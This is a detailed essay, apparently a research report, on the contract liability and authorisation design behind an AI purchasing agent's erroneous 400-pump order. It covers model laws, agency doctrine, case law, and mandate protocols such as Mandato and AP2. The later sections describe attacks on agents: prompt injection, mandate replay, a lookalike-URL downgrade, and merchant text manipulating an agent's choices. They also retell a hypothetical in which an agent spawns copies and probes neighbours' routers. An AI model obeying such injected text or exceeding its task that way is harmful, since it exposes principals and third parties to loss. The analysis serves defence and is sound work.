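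Section 101(h) of E-SIGN also makes the contract depend on attribution but does not define when software's action is attributable to someone, so a court must rely on other law, usually the state's version of section 9.

None of these provisions deals with software that exceeds its instructions. Under section 9, the effect of an attributed record depends on the context, including any agreement between the parties, and section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law. The supplier can therefore show fairly easily that the order was the manufacturer's. The manufacturer then needs a rule of contract law that releases it, such as the rule on mistake. UETA's own rule on correcting errors won't help, because it protects humans who make errors while dealing with someone else's software.

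### The UNCITRAL rules, in order

The Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL (2025) published with a guide for legislators, addresses attribution more directly. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, and the UN General Assembly recommended it to all states that December. AI agents fall within its scope because it covers any computer system that can act without a human necessarily reviewing or intervening, including systems that may produce different outputs from the same input. The drafters avoided calling such systems "autonomous" because the word might suggest that they have a will.

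Article 7 works through attribution in this order:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing what a system does, that procedure applies between them.
2. If they have not, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. Nobody can escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law decides what follows from attribution, such as whether the manufacturer owes €360,000.

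The two companies might have agreed, for example, that an order for more than 100 pumps counts as the manufacturer's only once a purchasing manager has entered a code. Without that code, the order for 400 would not count as the manufacturer's. The rules of an online marketplace can also set such a procedure if both companies have accepted them.

Without such an agreement, a court has to identify the user. UNCITRAL suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited from the action, what the contract was for, and how the trade and the parties usually operate. The user does not need to know about each step the system takes. In the pump case, these factors all point to the manufacturer.

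Deciding who is bound would be harder if an outside procurement firm had used the AI agent to buy for the manufacturer, on software run by a cloud company. The cloud company is probably not the user, since it operates the system for others rather than using it to place an order. The procurement firm may well be the user. If so, agency law would determine whether the firm's order binds the manufacturer, because Article 7 does not change agency law.

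If an attacker uses prompt injection to make the manufacturer's system place an order, UNCITRAL's guide seems to imply that the order is still attributed to the manufacturer, as the system's usual user. The guide lists interference by third parties among the causes of unexpected actions under Article 8, which applies only to actions that the law has already attributed to a party. The manufacturer could argue that the attacker was using the system, since the attacker controls the order and may profit from it, but the guide makes this argument weak.

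### The optional exception

Article 8 lets the manufacturer disown an action if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the manufacturer did not expect it. The article is in square brackets, which means that each state can choose whether to include it. Some of the delegates who drafted the Model Law thought existing contract law was enough and worried that a special rule would interfere with it.

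Suppose the manufacturer has ordered between 30 and 45 pumps every quarter for six years. Its AI agent then orders 400, and an experienced salesperson at the supplier accepts the order without questioning it. The manufacturer has a good case on both conditions. If this had been the manufacturer's first order, the supplier would have had nothing to compare it with, so the second condition would fail and the manufacturer would have to pay.

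The first condition may become harder to meet as people learn more about AI agents. A supplier could argue that the manufacturer could have expected the error, because everyone knows AI agents sometimes get quantities wrong. The manufacturer would reply that the test concerns the particular action, and that knowing AI agents make mistakes is different from expecting an order for 400 pumps. But the same knowledge makes the second condition easier to meet, because it gives the supplier more reason to question a strange order.

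It is also unclear how much of the order would still bind the manufacturer. Article 8 stops the supplier from relying on "that action", which could mean the entire order, including the 40 pumps the manufacturer did want. UNCITRAL's guide says a party can also use the article against particular terms of a contract, so a court might strike out only the quantity. The article does not say who has to prove that the two conditions are met.

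The Model Law has force only in states that enact it. Kern's 2026 review of the text, *From Code to Consent*, had no case studies of national adoption to draw on and warned that states may differ over whether to include Article 8. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, the Commonwealth adopted a wider model law in September 2025, intended to help its members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the Model Law. The Commonwealth text also has no force in a member state until that state enacts it.

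Companies can apply the Model Law to their contract now by adding a one-sentence clause that Kern suggests. Courts may reach a similar result without the clause. Kern reports that most German legal writers treat AI as the user's tool, so a buyer is bound by its AI system's order if the order looks binding to the seller. On this view, the buyer formed a general intention to make contracts when it put the system into operation, and that intention covers whatever the system does.

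### Rules for consumers and terms for businesses

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent non-profit that recommends reforms to European law, goes further for consumers. In 2025 it published model rules on "digital assistants", AI software that shops for a consumer. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes Article 22 of these rules as limiting how far an assistant's actions are attributed to the consumer when the assistant deviates from reasonable expectations. UNCITRAL's Article 8, by contrast, leaves attribution in place and only stops the other side from relying on the result. The Institute's description of Article 22 also mentions no requirement that the trader knew, or should have known, that something was wrong.

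This shifts a good deal of risk to shops. If a consumer's assistant orders 40 kettles instead of four, the shop may have packed them before it hears of the problem. At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this was fair to traders. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission warned that some of the rules might hold back innovation. But consumers have less chance than companies to test the software or negotiate a contract about it. The rules also try to prevent such orders. Article 6 requires suppliers of assistants to build in a way for consumers to confirm or object to purchases, or to let consumers opt out entirely.

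ELI and UNCITRAL are jointly drafting contract terms for businesses. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) start from the rule that a party bears the legal effects of what its system does. They offer several ways to treat an "unexpected outcome", a phrase for which they found no common definition. ELI has not yet approved the text, which is a working draft from May 2026.

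The choice of definition could decide the pump case:

| An outcome is unexpected if it | The limit of 40 is only in the manufacturer's settings | The limit of 40 is also in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Falls outside the parameters or purposes in the contract | Expected, unless 400 pumps fall outside the contract's purposes | Unexpected |
| Is something the parties could not reasonably expect | Depends on matters such as past orders | Probably unexpected |
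| Deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set in accordance with the contract | Probably unexpected | Unexpected |

The last definition is risky for a supplier, which could lose a sale because of a number in the buyer's settings that it could not see. The first is safer because the supplier can read the contract and reject any order above 40.

The parties also choose what happens after an unexpected outcome. In the simplest version, the manufacturer is not bound. In another, it can object, but the order stands unless the supplier agrees to release the manufacturer. In a third, the manufacturer is bound unless it objects promptly.

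The remaining version favours the manufacturer by letting it either accept or reject the order, so long as it gives prompt notice. If the market price of a pump rises from €900 to €1,000 before the manufacturer decides, it can accept all 400 and save €40,000 compared with buying them elsewhere. If the price falls to €800, it can reject the order and save the same amount by buying elsewhere. The supplier bears the cost either way, so if it agrees to this version at all, it should insist on defining "prompt" in hours.

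In another term, each party promises that its system's settings match the contract's limits. If the contract sets a limit of 40 and an employee typed 400 into the settings, the manufacturer might not be bound by the order but still owe damages for breaking that promise. The parties can also list the systems they will accept. Under one option, a company that uses an unlisted system bears the effects of the system's actions, compensates the other side for its losses and, if the parties wish, gives up the exception for unexpected outcomes.

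### Is an AI agent a legal agent?

The statutes and model texts mostly treat an AI agent as a tool. The alternative is to borrow from agency law, which already has rules for someone who exceeds their instructions when buying things for another person. An agent can bind its principal (the person it acts for) in two main ways. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains, the agent may have *actual authority*, which the principal granted expressly or by implication. Or it may have *apparent* or *ostensible authority*, which arises when the principal's words or conduct suggest to an outsider that the agent has authority, and the outsider reasonably relies on this.

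Deborah DeMott, who was the reporter for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, argues in a May 2026 paper that AI agents are not legal agents. Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of the paper, sets out the argument, which has four steps:

1. Agency is a relationship between two persons, and both must consent to it.
2. The agent owes the principal loyalty, works under the principal's control and is liable for losses it causes, so it needs assets of its own.
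3. Software is not a person and has no legal capacity. Only a legislature can change that, however sophisticated the software becomes.
4. An AI agent is therefore an instrument that its developer creates and its user deploys, and not the legal agent of either.

The first three steps are hard to dispute as a description of current law in most countries. Kern cites a 2023 law in the United Arab Emirates as giving legal capacity to trading technology, but even there, liability for what the technology does falls on the business that uses it.

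The main disagreement is about what follows from the fourth step, because the law can apply some agency rules to software without calling it a legal agent. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that attribution through agency law serves the practical purposes of AI personhood without granting AI systems moral standing. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* prefers agency law because courts can adapt existing rules case by case, whereas nobody can foresee every complication and design a complete set of rules from scratch. DeMott warns that borrowing agency rules selectively could detach legal terms from the doctrines that give them meaning. But she accepts that apparent authority could help establish liability when a company presents a tool to outsiders as if it were an agent.

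Mik doubts that last point because apparent authority depends on an outsider seeing two parties, a principal and an agent. A customer who talks to Amazon's shopping bot probably thinks of it as Amazon. The doctrine would be even harder to apply if the software worked invisibly or if two AI agents dealt with each other. Mik adds that if the software is a tool, its user is liable anyway, so apparent authority isn't needed.

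Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, supports Mik's view of how people see such software. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another.

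Moffatt won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case was also about a false statement, so it doesn't settle whether a company must honour a contract that its software had no permission to make. Still, a manufacturer that blames its AI agent as if it were a disobedient employee can expect that defence to be rejected too.

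Agency law also governs the relationship between agent and principal, and these rules may be more useful than the rules on authority. A human purchasing agent must tell the principal about material facts and may not take secret commissions. AI agents raise the same concerns. Lee's *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals* points out that developers persistently influence what an AI agent does for its user, in partly hidden ways, and argues that present agency law cannot deal with this adequately. If the purchasing agent's developer earned a fee from the supplier for each pump sold, the manufacturer would want to know. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* notes that no rule requires companies to disclose such conflicts to consumers, and proposes a duty of loyalty for the developers and deployers of consumer AI agents. Such a duty could give a consumer in the manufacturer's position a claim against the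 developer, but it would not in itself cancel the purchase.

Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying these problems but doubts that its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic because software design can restrain an AI agent, arguably more strongly than the law restrains a human. For example, a server that processes an AI agent's orders can reject anything above a limit of 40, whereas a human buyer with the same limit can sign for 400 and face the consequences later.

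### Where the choice changes the result

If the manufacturer has no such server, the two approaches can lead to different outcomes:

| What the supplier knew | If the AI agent is an instrument | If agency rules on authority apply |
|---|---|---|
| It had no reason to doubt the order | The manufacturer is bound | The manufacturer is bound if its conduct made the AI agent appear to have authority |
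| It should have been suspicious, but was not | The answer depends on the local law of mistake, or on Article 8 | The manufacturer is not bound, because the supplier's belief was unreasonable |
| It knew about the limit of 40 | The manufacturer is probably not bound, because the supplier knew of the mistake | The manufacturer is not bound |

The results differ most in the middle row. English law generally releases a party from its own mistake only if the other side actually knew of it, so a supplier who carelessly missed the mistake could hold the manufacturer to 400 pumps. American law can also release a party if the other side had reason to know. Under agency law, the result depends on whether the supplier reasonably believed the AI agent had authority, and an order ten times the usual size might have required the supplier to telephone the manufacturer first. Article 8 of the Model Law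 brings the instrument approach closer to agency law because it also takes into account what the supplier should have known. This may be why Tang asked whether ELI's rules, which treat digital assistants as tools, really depart from agency theory.

The burden of proof also differs. A supplier that relies on agency has to prove actual or apparent authority, whereas a manufacturer that pleads mistake has to prove the mistake. In a first transaction between strangers, with little evidence of authority or mistake, the burden could decide the case. Under either approach, someone also has to show what the AI agent's limit was at the time, which is difficult if the only record is in the manufacturer's files.

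If a human agent exceeds their authority and the principal is not bound, the outsider they dealt with can usually sue the agent, who is taken to have promised that the authority existed. If the principal is bound, it can recover its loss from the agent. An AI agent has no money, so if its principal was not bound, the outsider would have nobody to sue except perhaps the developer. A court that applied agency law's limits on authority to AI agents without replacing this remedy would leave the outsider worse off than if they had dealt with a human agent.

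The instrument approach, with an exception like Article 8, seems better for orders between businesses. The manufacturer chose the AI agent and could have capped its orders, while the supplier could not see the instructions. The exception protects the manufacturer from a supplier that noticed an obvious mistake and kept quiet.

### Whose knowledge counts

That exception, like the law of mistake, depends on what the supplier knew. If the supplier used software to accept the order, its staff may not have known about it.

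In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades made by software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a technical oversight cut its pricing software off from outside market data, leaving few orders on the exchange. Its system then automatically began to close the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, by buying Ether, a cryptocurrency, at whatever price was on offer. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to offer Ether at about 10 Bitcoin each whenever there was too little market data to work out a price. The trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them the next day, and B2C2 sued.

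Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the customers had bought by mistake and B2C2 must have known it. Since nobody at B2C2 had seen the trades happen, the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority examined what the programmer of B2C2's software knew from the time of writing the program until the contracts were made. The software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, so it did only what the programmer had told it to. The programmer had not known that the customers would be trading under a mistake. The majority also held that any mistake was about how the exchange worked, not about a term of the contracts. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 by reversing the trades.

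Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered it obvious that something had gone badly wrong. His test is close to the one in Article 8, under which it is enough that the supplier should have known.

The majority's test is difficult to apply to AI agents. If the supplier's AI agent accepts an order for 400 pumps, the "programmer" could be the company that trained the model, the firm that built the sales software, or the employee who wrote "accept orders from existing customers" in its instructions. None of them is likely to have thought about this buyer, so the manufacturer could almost never prove that the supplier knew of its mistake. AI agents are also usually not deterministic, which removes the majority's reason for treating the programmer's mind as a guide to what the program would do. The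 trial judge in Quoine suggested that the law might need to develop for AI that could be said to have a mind of its own.

UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on state of mind to the Model Law. One suggestion was to infer what a party knew or intended from how its system was designed and the circumstances in which the party deployed it. The drafters left the question to judges because national laws and individual cases vary so much.

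Agency law generally treats a principal as knowing the material facts that its agent knows. DeMott says applying this rule to AI could simplify litigation, but Mik urges caution, because a company might be deemed to know everything in the model its software runs on. That objection is strongest for facts that are difficult to extract from the model's internal numbers, and much weaker for facts the software has written down. Suppose the supplier's AI agent notes in its log that the order is ten times the usual size and probably an error, and then accepts it. On the majority's approach in Quoine, the supplier may not have known of the mistake, because no human read the note. Under Article 8, the manufacturer could argue that a company that lets software accept its orders can reasonably be expected to know what that software has flagged.

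## Proving what an AI agent was allowed to do

The manufacturer's defence depends on a limit of 40 pumps that the supplier never saw. If the only record of that limit is in the manufacturer's own settings, the supplier may suspect that someone added it after the order went wrong. A mandate can address this suspicion. It is a signed statement of what an AI agent may do, for whom, within what limits and for how long. If the manufacturer signed and timestamped a mandate before the order, it can't change the limit afterwards without anyone noticing.

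### The fields of a mandate

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) gives a detailed design for a proxy, a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools and checks each request before passing it on. The proxy works with the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside software. Racioppi modelled the mandate on the Italian civil-law contract of the same name, under which one person acts in the name of another.

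| Field | What it contains | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique reference | Mandate 2026-014 |
| Principal | The person or organisation giving the authority, tied to a verifiable identity | The manufacturer, identified by its seal certificate |
| AI agent | A key pair, a fingerprint of the installation, and the model version | The purchasing agent |
| Permitted tools | The functions the AI agent may call | "Place order" |
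| Parameter limits | Permitted values for each function | 1 to 40 pumps, from a listed supplier |
| Oversight class | Automatic, needs confirmation, or forbidden | Automatic |
| Quota | A limit on totals or frequency | €36,000 in the quarter |
| Conditions | Circumstances such as time of day, session and purpose | Office hours, for factory maintenance |
| Validity | Start and end dates | 1 October to 31 December |
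| Sub-delegation | Whether the AI agent may pass authority on, and how many levels down | One level |
| Signature | The principal's signature over all the other fields | The manufacturer's seal |

Because the mandate names the model version, the manufacturer may have to sign a new mandate after every update. This is a nuisance, but it makes someone decide whether the updated software should have the same authority.

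Racioppi deliberately kept the language for parameter limits small. It can check for exact values, values from a list, number ranges, the first characters of an identifier, and whether a field is present or absent. This means anyone can explain a decision in one line per rule, and no AI model takes part in making it. But the language can't multiply quantity by price, so a cap on the value of a single order works only if the ordering tool has a field for the total.

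### Permit, escalate or deny

Mandato groups a tool, its limits, its oversight class and its quota into a "grant". Suppose the manufacturer's mandate contains two grants for ordering pumps:

- Grant A allows up to 40 pumps per order automatically, with a quota of €36,000 for the quarter.
- Grant B allows up to 100 pumps per order, but a human must confirm each one.

For each order, the proxy checks the signatures, dates and conditions, then looks for a grant whose tool, limits and quota fit the order. It permits the order if it finds an automatic grant, escalates it to a human if it finds only grants that need confirmation, and otherwise denies it.

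| Order, in sequence | Grant A | Grant B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pumps (€27,000) | Fits, and leaves €9,000 of the quota | Fits | Permit |
| 15 pumps (€13,500) | Exceeds the remaining quota by €4,500 | Fits | Escalate |
| 400 pumps (€360,000) | Exceeds the limit | Exceeds the limit | Deny |

When the proxy escalates the 15-pump order, it holds the order and shows it to a manager beside the clause that triggered the check. The order for 400 pumps never reaches the supplier, so there is no sale to litigate.

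Racioppi requires only that a quota is "not exhausted", and this check has to count the order under review. Otherwise the 15-pump order would pass automatically, because €9,000 was still left. As the rule is written, an automatic grant also prevails over a forbidden one that fits the same order. If a manufacturer allows orders to every supplier and then forbids one of them, orders to that supplier will still go through. To block them, the manufacturer would need to leave the supplier off the permitted list.

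The proxy also has to be the AI agent's only route to its tools, so Mandato's tool servers accept connections only from the proxy. But if the mandate also lets the agent send email, the agent can write "please send 400 pumps" to the supplier, and a range check on a quantity field won't catch a number in free text. Racioppi treats this kind of misuse, which satisfies every rule, as out of scope.

### Passing authority down a chain

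The purchasing agent might hand part of its work to a second AI agent that deals only with spare parts. It does so by issuing a sub-mandate, which can be no wider than its own mandate.

| | The purchasing agent's mandate | A valid sub-mandate | An invalid sub-mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic orders | Up to 40 pumps | Up to 20 pumps | Up to 60 pumps |
| Larger orders, up to 100 | Need confirmation | Need confirmation | Automatic |
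| Suppliers | Three named companies | One of the three | A fourth company |
| Conditions | Office hours | Office hours, for one factory only | None |
| Valid until | 31 December | 15 November | 31 January |

To check the chain, the proxy verifies the signature on each mandate and compares each sub-mandate with the one above it, field by field. If any check fails, it denies the order. A sub-mandate must keep every condition in the mandate above it and can add its own, because dropping a condition could allow orders that the mandate above rules out.

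The rule stops an AI agent from giving away authority it never had. Without it, an agent under an attacker's control could sign a sub-mandate for 400 pumps, and every signature in the chain would still be valid. The rule lets the proxy verify that each order at the bottom of the chain stays within the limits the manufacturer signed at the top, whatever the AI agents in between have done.

That guarantee covers each order but not the total. The purchasing agent could issue ten sub-mandates for 40 pumps each, none wider than its own, and the ten recipients could order 400 pumps between them. To prevent this, all ten would have to draw on one shared quota. Racioppi lists how quotas interact with delegation as an open design question, and Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined totals as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising AI agents.

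Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe a possible solution in *Provable Authority*. Their Authority Protocol, designed by the company ChainIT, reserves money against the budget before it authorises a payment. If two AI agents try to spend the last €36,000 at the same moment, the system reserves the money for one of them in a single indivisible step and refuses the other. Every AI agent sharing the budget has to use the same reservation system, so the design gives up some of the independence that makes chains attractive.

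### Taking a mandate back

In Mandato, the principal revokes a mandate by signing a notice that refers to its identifier. The notice takes time to reach every proxy, so each proxy refuses all requests once its revocation data exceed a maximum age.

Suppose the maximum age of a proxy's data is ten minutes. The proxy updates its data at 9:59 and then loses its connection, and the manufacturer revokes the mandate at 10:00. The proxy can keep permitting orders until 10:09, when it starts refusing all of them. A maximum of one minute would shorten the exposure, but a brief network fault would then stop all purchasing. Either limit is far shorter than the 48 hours for which a stolen seal key might keep working.

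Revocation is harder if the supplier does the checking. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026), verifying one common format takes about ten lines of code and no network calls. That is convenient, but a supplier that makes no network calls can't discover that the manufacturer has revoked the mandate. Blackburn and colleagues accept a recent copy of the revocation status for a routine payment but require a live query for a risky one.

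### Mandates that the seller can check

A Mandato proxy can work without the supplier seeing the mandate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead gives the seller evidence to check for itself. Google released AP2 in 2025 and published a second version in April 2026. Work to standardise it will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates the goods from the money. A checkout mandate covers what the AI agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the wallet and payment companies. Each can be "open", which means that it contains limits, or "closed", which means that it authorises one finished order. When the user won't be present for the purchase, the process works like this:

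1. The user reviews the limits on a screen that no AI model controls, and approves the open mandates. These also contain the AI agent's public key, so no other software can use them.
2. The AI agent puts together an order, and the merchant signs it.
3. The AI agent signs the closed mandates with its own key. Both contain the hash of the merchant's signed order.
4. The merchant checks the signatures, the hash and the limits on the goods. The payment side checks the limits on the money.

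The hash prevents anyone from reusing a payment approval for 40 pumps on an order for 400. If the user is present, they approve the finished order directly, so open mandates are unnecessary.

The AI agent shows the merchant only the details it needs. Some details appear in the signed text only as hashes, each computed with a random value so that nobody can guess the contents, and the agent reveals the relevant ones. If a mandate lists three permitted suppliers, each supplier sees only its own name. The pump supplier would also see the permitted quantity but not the payment budget, which protects the manufacturer's bargaining position if the two are still negotiating.

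The standard limits suit a single purchase better than ongoing authority to buy. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the order to match the mandate's quantity exactly, so a mandate for 40 pumps does not cover an order for 400 or 39. The AI agent also cannot split the 40 pumps across several orders. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last one hour. Short lifetimes make revocation less important, but a company that wants an AI agent to buy parts all quarter would have to keep approving new mandates or accept longer-lasting ones.

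The phrase "signed by the user" can mean different things in AP2. In one version, the user signs with their own credential. In another, the company that provides the AI agent records the user's consent and signs with its own key. The supplier then has only the provider's word that the manufacturer agreed, which is weaker evidence than the manufacturer's own seal.

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google for the same purpose. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes it as a draft, version 0.1. According to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a purchase made without the user present has three layers, which contain the user's public key, the user's limits and the AI agent's purchase. Each later layer is cryptographically tied to the one before. The FIDO Alliance says the user must first complete a biometric check. The Paypers reports that merchants get enough information to decide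 whether to ask for further confirmation.

Birch welcomes such schemes but points out that they are card-network solutions. On their own, they don't give a merchant portable, legally recognised proof of who the principal is and what it authorised. European Business Wallets might fill that gap. A €360,000 order on 30-day credit, for example, may not go through a card network.

OAuth, an older and much more widely used standard, lets an application act for a user without knowing the user's password. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) explains that the user logs in to a server and consents, and the server issues a token that states what the application may do and for how long. The token's contents then stay fixed, and passing authority from one AI agent to another requires nested tokens. An OAuth extension can carry more detailed permissions, such as a limit of 40 pumps. But the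 token mainly gives access to a service, and the user has not signed anything that a supplier could show a judge.

Verifiable Credentials, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), are more basic. *A Survey on Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2024) describes how an issuer signs claims about someone, the holder presents them, and a verifier looks up the public keys to check the claims. The format can hold a mandate, but separate rules must define what "up to 40 pumps" means and who must check the limit. AP2's first version used this format, according to *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), and Mastercard plans to add it to Verifiable Intent.

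| System | What the user signs | What the merchant sees | What ties it to the transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandato | Limits for a period | Nothing, unless the user shares the mandate | The proxy's decision on each request |
| AP2, user present | The finished order and payment | The approved order | The hash of the merchant's signed order |
| AP2, user absent | Limits, with the AI agent's public key | The relevant limits and the AI agent's signed order | The same hash, plus a hash of the open mandate |
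| Verifiable Intent, user absent | Limits | The details needed for its checks | Links between the layers |
| OAuth | Nothing, because the user consents on a screen | A token, if the merchant runs the service it opens | Usually nothing beyond the token's general permissions |
| W3C Verifiable Credentials | Depends on the application | The claims that the holder presents | Depends on the application |

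In the pump dispute, AP2's approach has a clear advantage over Mandato's. A supplier that has received a mandate for 40 pumps can hardly claim it had no reason to doubt an order for 400, which matters a good deal in deciding whether the order binds the manufacturer.

### One mandate, many orders

Suppose the AI agent has a valid mandate to buy 40 pumps. It sends the order, the reply gets lost, and its software retries nine times. All ten copies carry genuine signatures, so a careless supplier might ship 400 pumps. An attacker who finds the order in a log file could also resend it on purpose. Security engineers call this a replay.

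Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, examined AP2 for eBay before the second version came out. They found that it called for signatures and expiry dates but did not require anyone to accept a mandate only once. It also did not require a check, at the moment of payment, that the mandate was meant for this merchant. They proposed putting a gateway in front of the merchant that makes two further checks:

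- **Context.** The mandate contains a hash of the task, the AI agent, the merchant and the permitted action. The gateway recalculates the hash from the request it has received and rejects any mismatch.
- **Single use.** The mandate contains a nonce, a value used only once. The gateway records it in one indivisible step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass. It can delete the nonce later, because by then the mandate is too old to be accepted anyway.

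In simulations, a checker that looked only at signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks, while the gateway stopped all of them without rejecting any genuine requests. That perfect score is expected, since the simulated attacks were exactly those the two checks are designed to block. The timing result is more useful: the checks added about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions per second, so delay is a poor reason to leave them out.

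AP2's second version added protection against replays. The AI agent's software must not sign a second overlapping order until it has a signed rejection of the first, and ordinary code, not the AI model, must enforce this rule. Payment companies are allowed but not required to reject duplicates. This puts the main duty on the buyer's software, although AP2's own guidance is to treat AI agents as potential attackers. A supplier would be wise to keep its own list of the nonces (single-use values) it has already received.

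*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around the new protection. When the AI agent looks for a merchant, an attacker answers first with a copy of the official AP2 web address that has a "1" in place of an "l". If the software compares addresses loosely, it accepts the fake and falls back to the first version of AP2, which lacks the new defences, and every later signature check still succeeds. Software can prevent this by requiring an exact match and refusing to fall back.

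### Which systems have been measured

| System | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| The gateway by Lan and colleagues | Simulated traffic and a mock merchant |
| AP2, second version | Attacks on a testbed that Aviv and colleagues built, because no complete public deployment was available |
| Ibrahim and Li's system for checking delegated authority at each request | Mathematical proofs, and speed tests on large artificial sets of permissions |
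| Verifiable Intent | A draft specification and an initial reference implementation |
| Authority Protocol | An architecture and an illustrative scenario |
| Mandato | A design and a test plan |

According to Birch, an AI agent in Denmark has already carried out a payment from start to finish for Danske Bank and Mastercard, so the payments themselves work. None of this evidence shows how often a mandate stops a wrong purchase in real use.

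Racioppi describes Mandato as a system under construction and sets targets that it could fail to meet. For automatic decisions, the added delay should stay within 5% of a tool's typical running time in 95% of cases. Speed is probably its smallest problem, given the gateway's results. Two other planned measurements matter more. One is the share of real permissions that fit the small language for limits, because staff who can't express the limit they want will be tempted to write a broader one. The other is how long people take to confirm escalated orders and how often they abandon them. If managers start approving everything to clear the queue, escalation will delay orders without providing a real check.

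### A signature is not an intention

If the principal's key was safe, a valid signature on a mandate is good evidence that the principal approved its text, but it doesn't prove that any human wanted the particular purchase that followed.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a user who asks an AI agent to buy one camera for no more than $50:

1. A software update has changed the instructions of the AI component that compares mandates with the user's request. It now accepts deviations that seem justified.
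2. A dishonest merchant writes in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80.
3. The merchant's quotation tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee. The AI agent copies the range into the mandate and leaves out any restriction on who may be paid.
4. The approval screen presents the $80 ceiling as headroom for the checkout. The user sees no warning and approves it.
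5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

Nobody forged anything, and the purchase falls within the limits that the user signed. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum, warn the user if the payee is unrestricted, and reject a maximum above the user's stated limit. These measures are sensible, but the last one works only if the user stated a limit in a form that ordinary software can read.

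An attacker can also influence what the agent chooses within its limits, without changing the limits themselves. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* describes a version of AP2 in which merchants control free-text fields in their product listings, and the AI agent builds its cart from the listings it ranks highest. The signatures cover the cart but not the reasons for the ranking. A pump supplier could write text that persuades the purchasing agent to prefer its overpriced pumps, and the order would pass every check if it stayed within 40 units and the budget.

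In the pump case, a mandate could help either side. If it contains a limit of 40, it is strong evidence that the manufacturer never authorised 400. But if the AI agent filled in a limit of 400 and the head of purchasing approved it without reading closely, the supplier has signed authority for an order that nobody wanted, and the manufacturer would have to argue that the mandate itself was a mistake. Racioppi adds that reading these mandates as acts of delegation is not settled legal doctrine.

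The Authority Protocol comes closest to proving intention. If an order falls outside the AI agent's limits, such as one that goes to a new payee or costs too much, a human with separate authority must approve it after a biometric check. The approval covers a hash of the exact transaction, including the payee and the amount, and produces a credential that works once, for that transaction only. The human might still tap "approve" without reading, but could no longer claim to have agreed only to a general limit. Orders within the limits need no human approval, so for those the manufacturer can prove only what it was willing to allow.

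## Linking an AI agent to someone who can be held responsible

A signed mandate helps the supplier only if the supplier can identify who is responsible for the AI agent that presents it. This is easy when the order carries the manufacturer's own seal, but much harder when a stranger's AI agent has passed the work to other AI agents, some of which no longer exist.

### One model, many copies

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of linking an AI agent to a responsible person with a story set in 2030. A householder accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up their internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out small open-source agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents are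 gone, and nobody admits to running the "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" listed in the logs.

It is hard to decide whether the seventeen copies are one AI agent or seventeen. An agent can also receive new instructions, new memories or a new model and keep its old name. There may be no correct count, but a claimant doesn't need one. What matters is how much each possible identifier reveals:

| What the identifier names | In the pump case | What the supplier learns | Weakness |
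|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A commercial model, by version | Which company developed it | Thousands of customers use the same one |
| The deployment | The purchasing agent, with its instructions and tools | Which system placed the order | The model and instructions can change under the same name |
| The running instance | The copy that wrote the order | Which logs to ask for | It may have existed for only a few seconds |
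| The account | The manufacturer's account with an AI provider | Who pays for the AI agent | The name may be false, or 50 agents may share the account |

To sue, the supplier needs the name of a person or organisation, an address for court papers, evidence linking that party to this order, and some prospect of payment. None of the four identifiers provides all of these. The most useful arrangement would tie the deployment to its operator's verified legal identity and give each instance a number, so that people can find the right logs. The record also has to outlast the software, since a lawsuit may begin years after the order.

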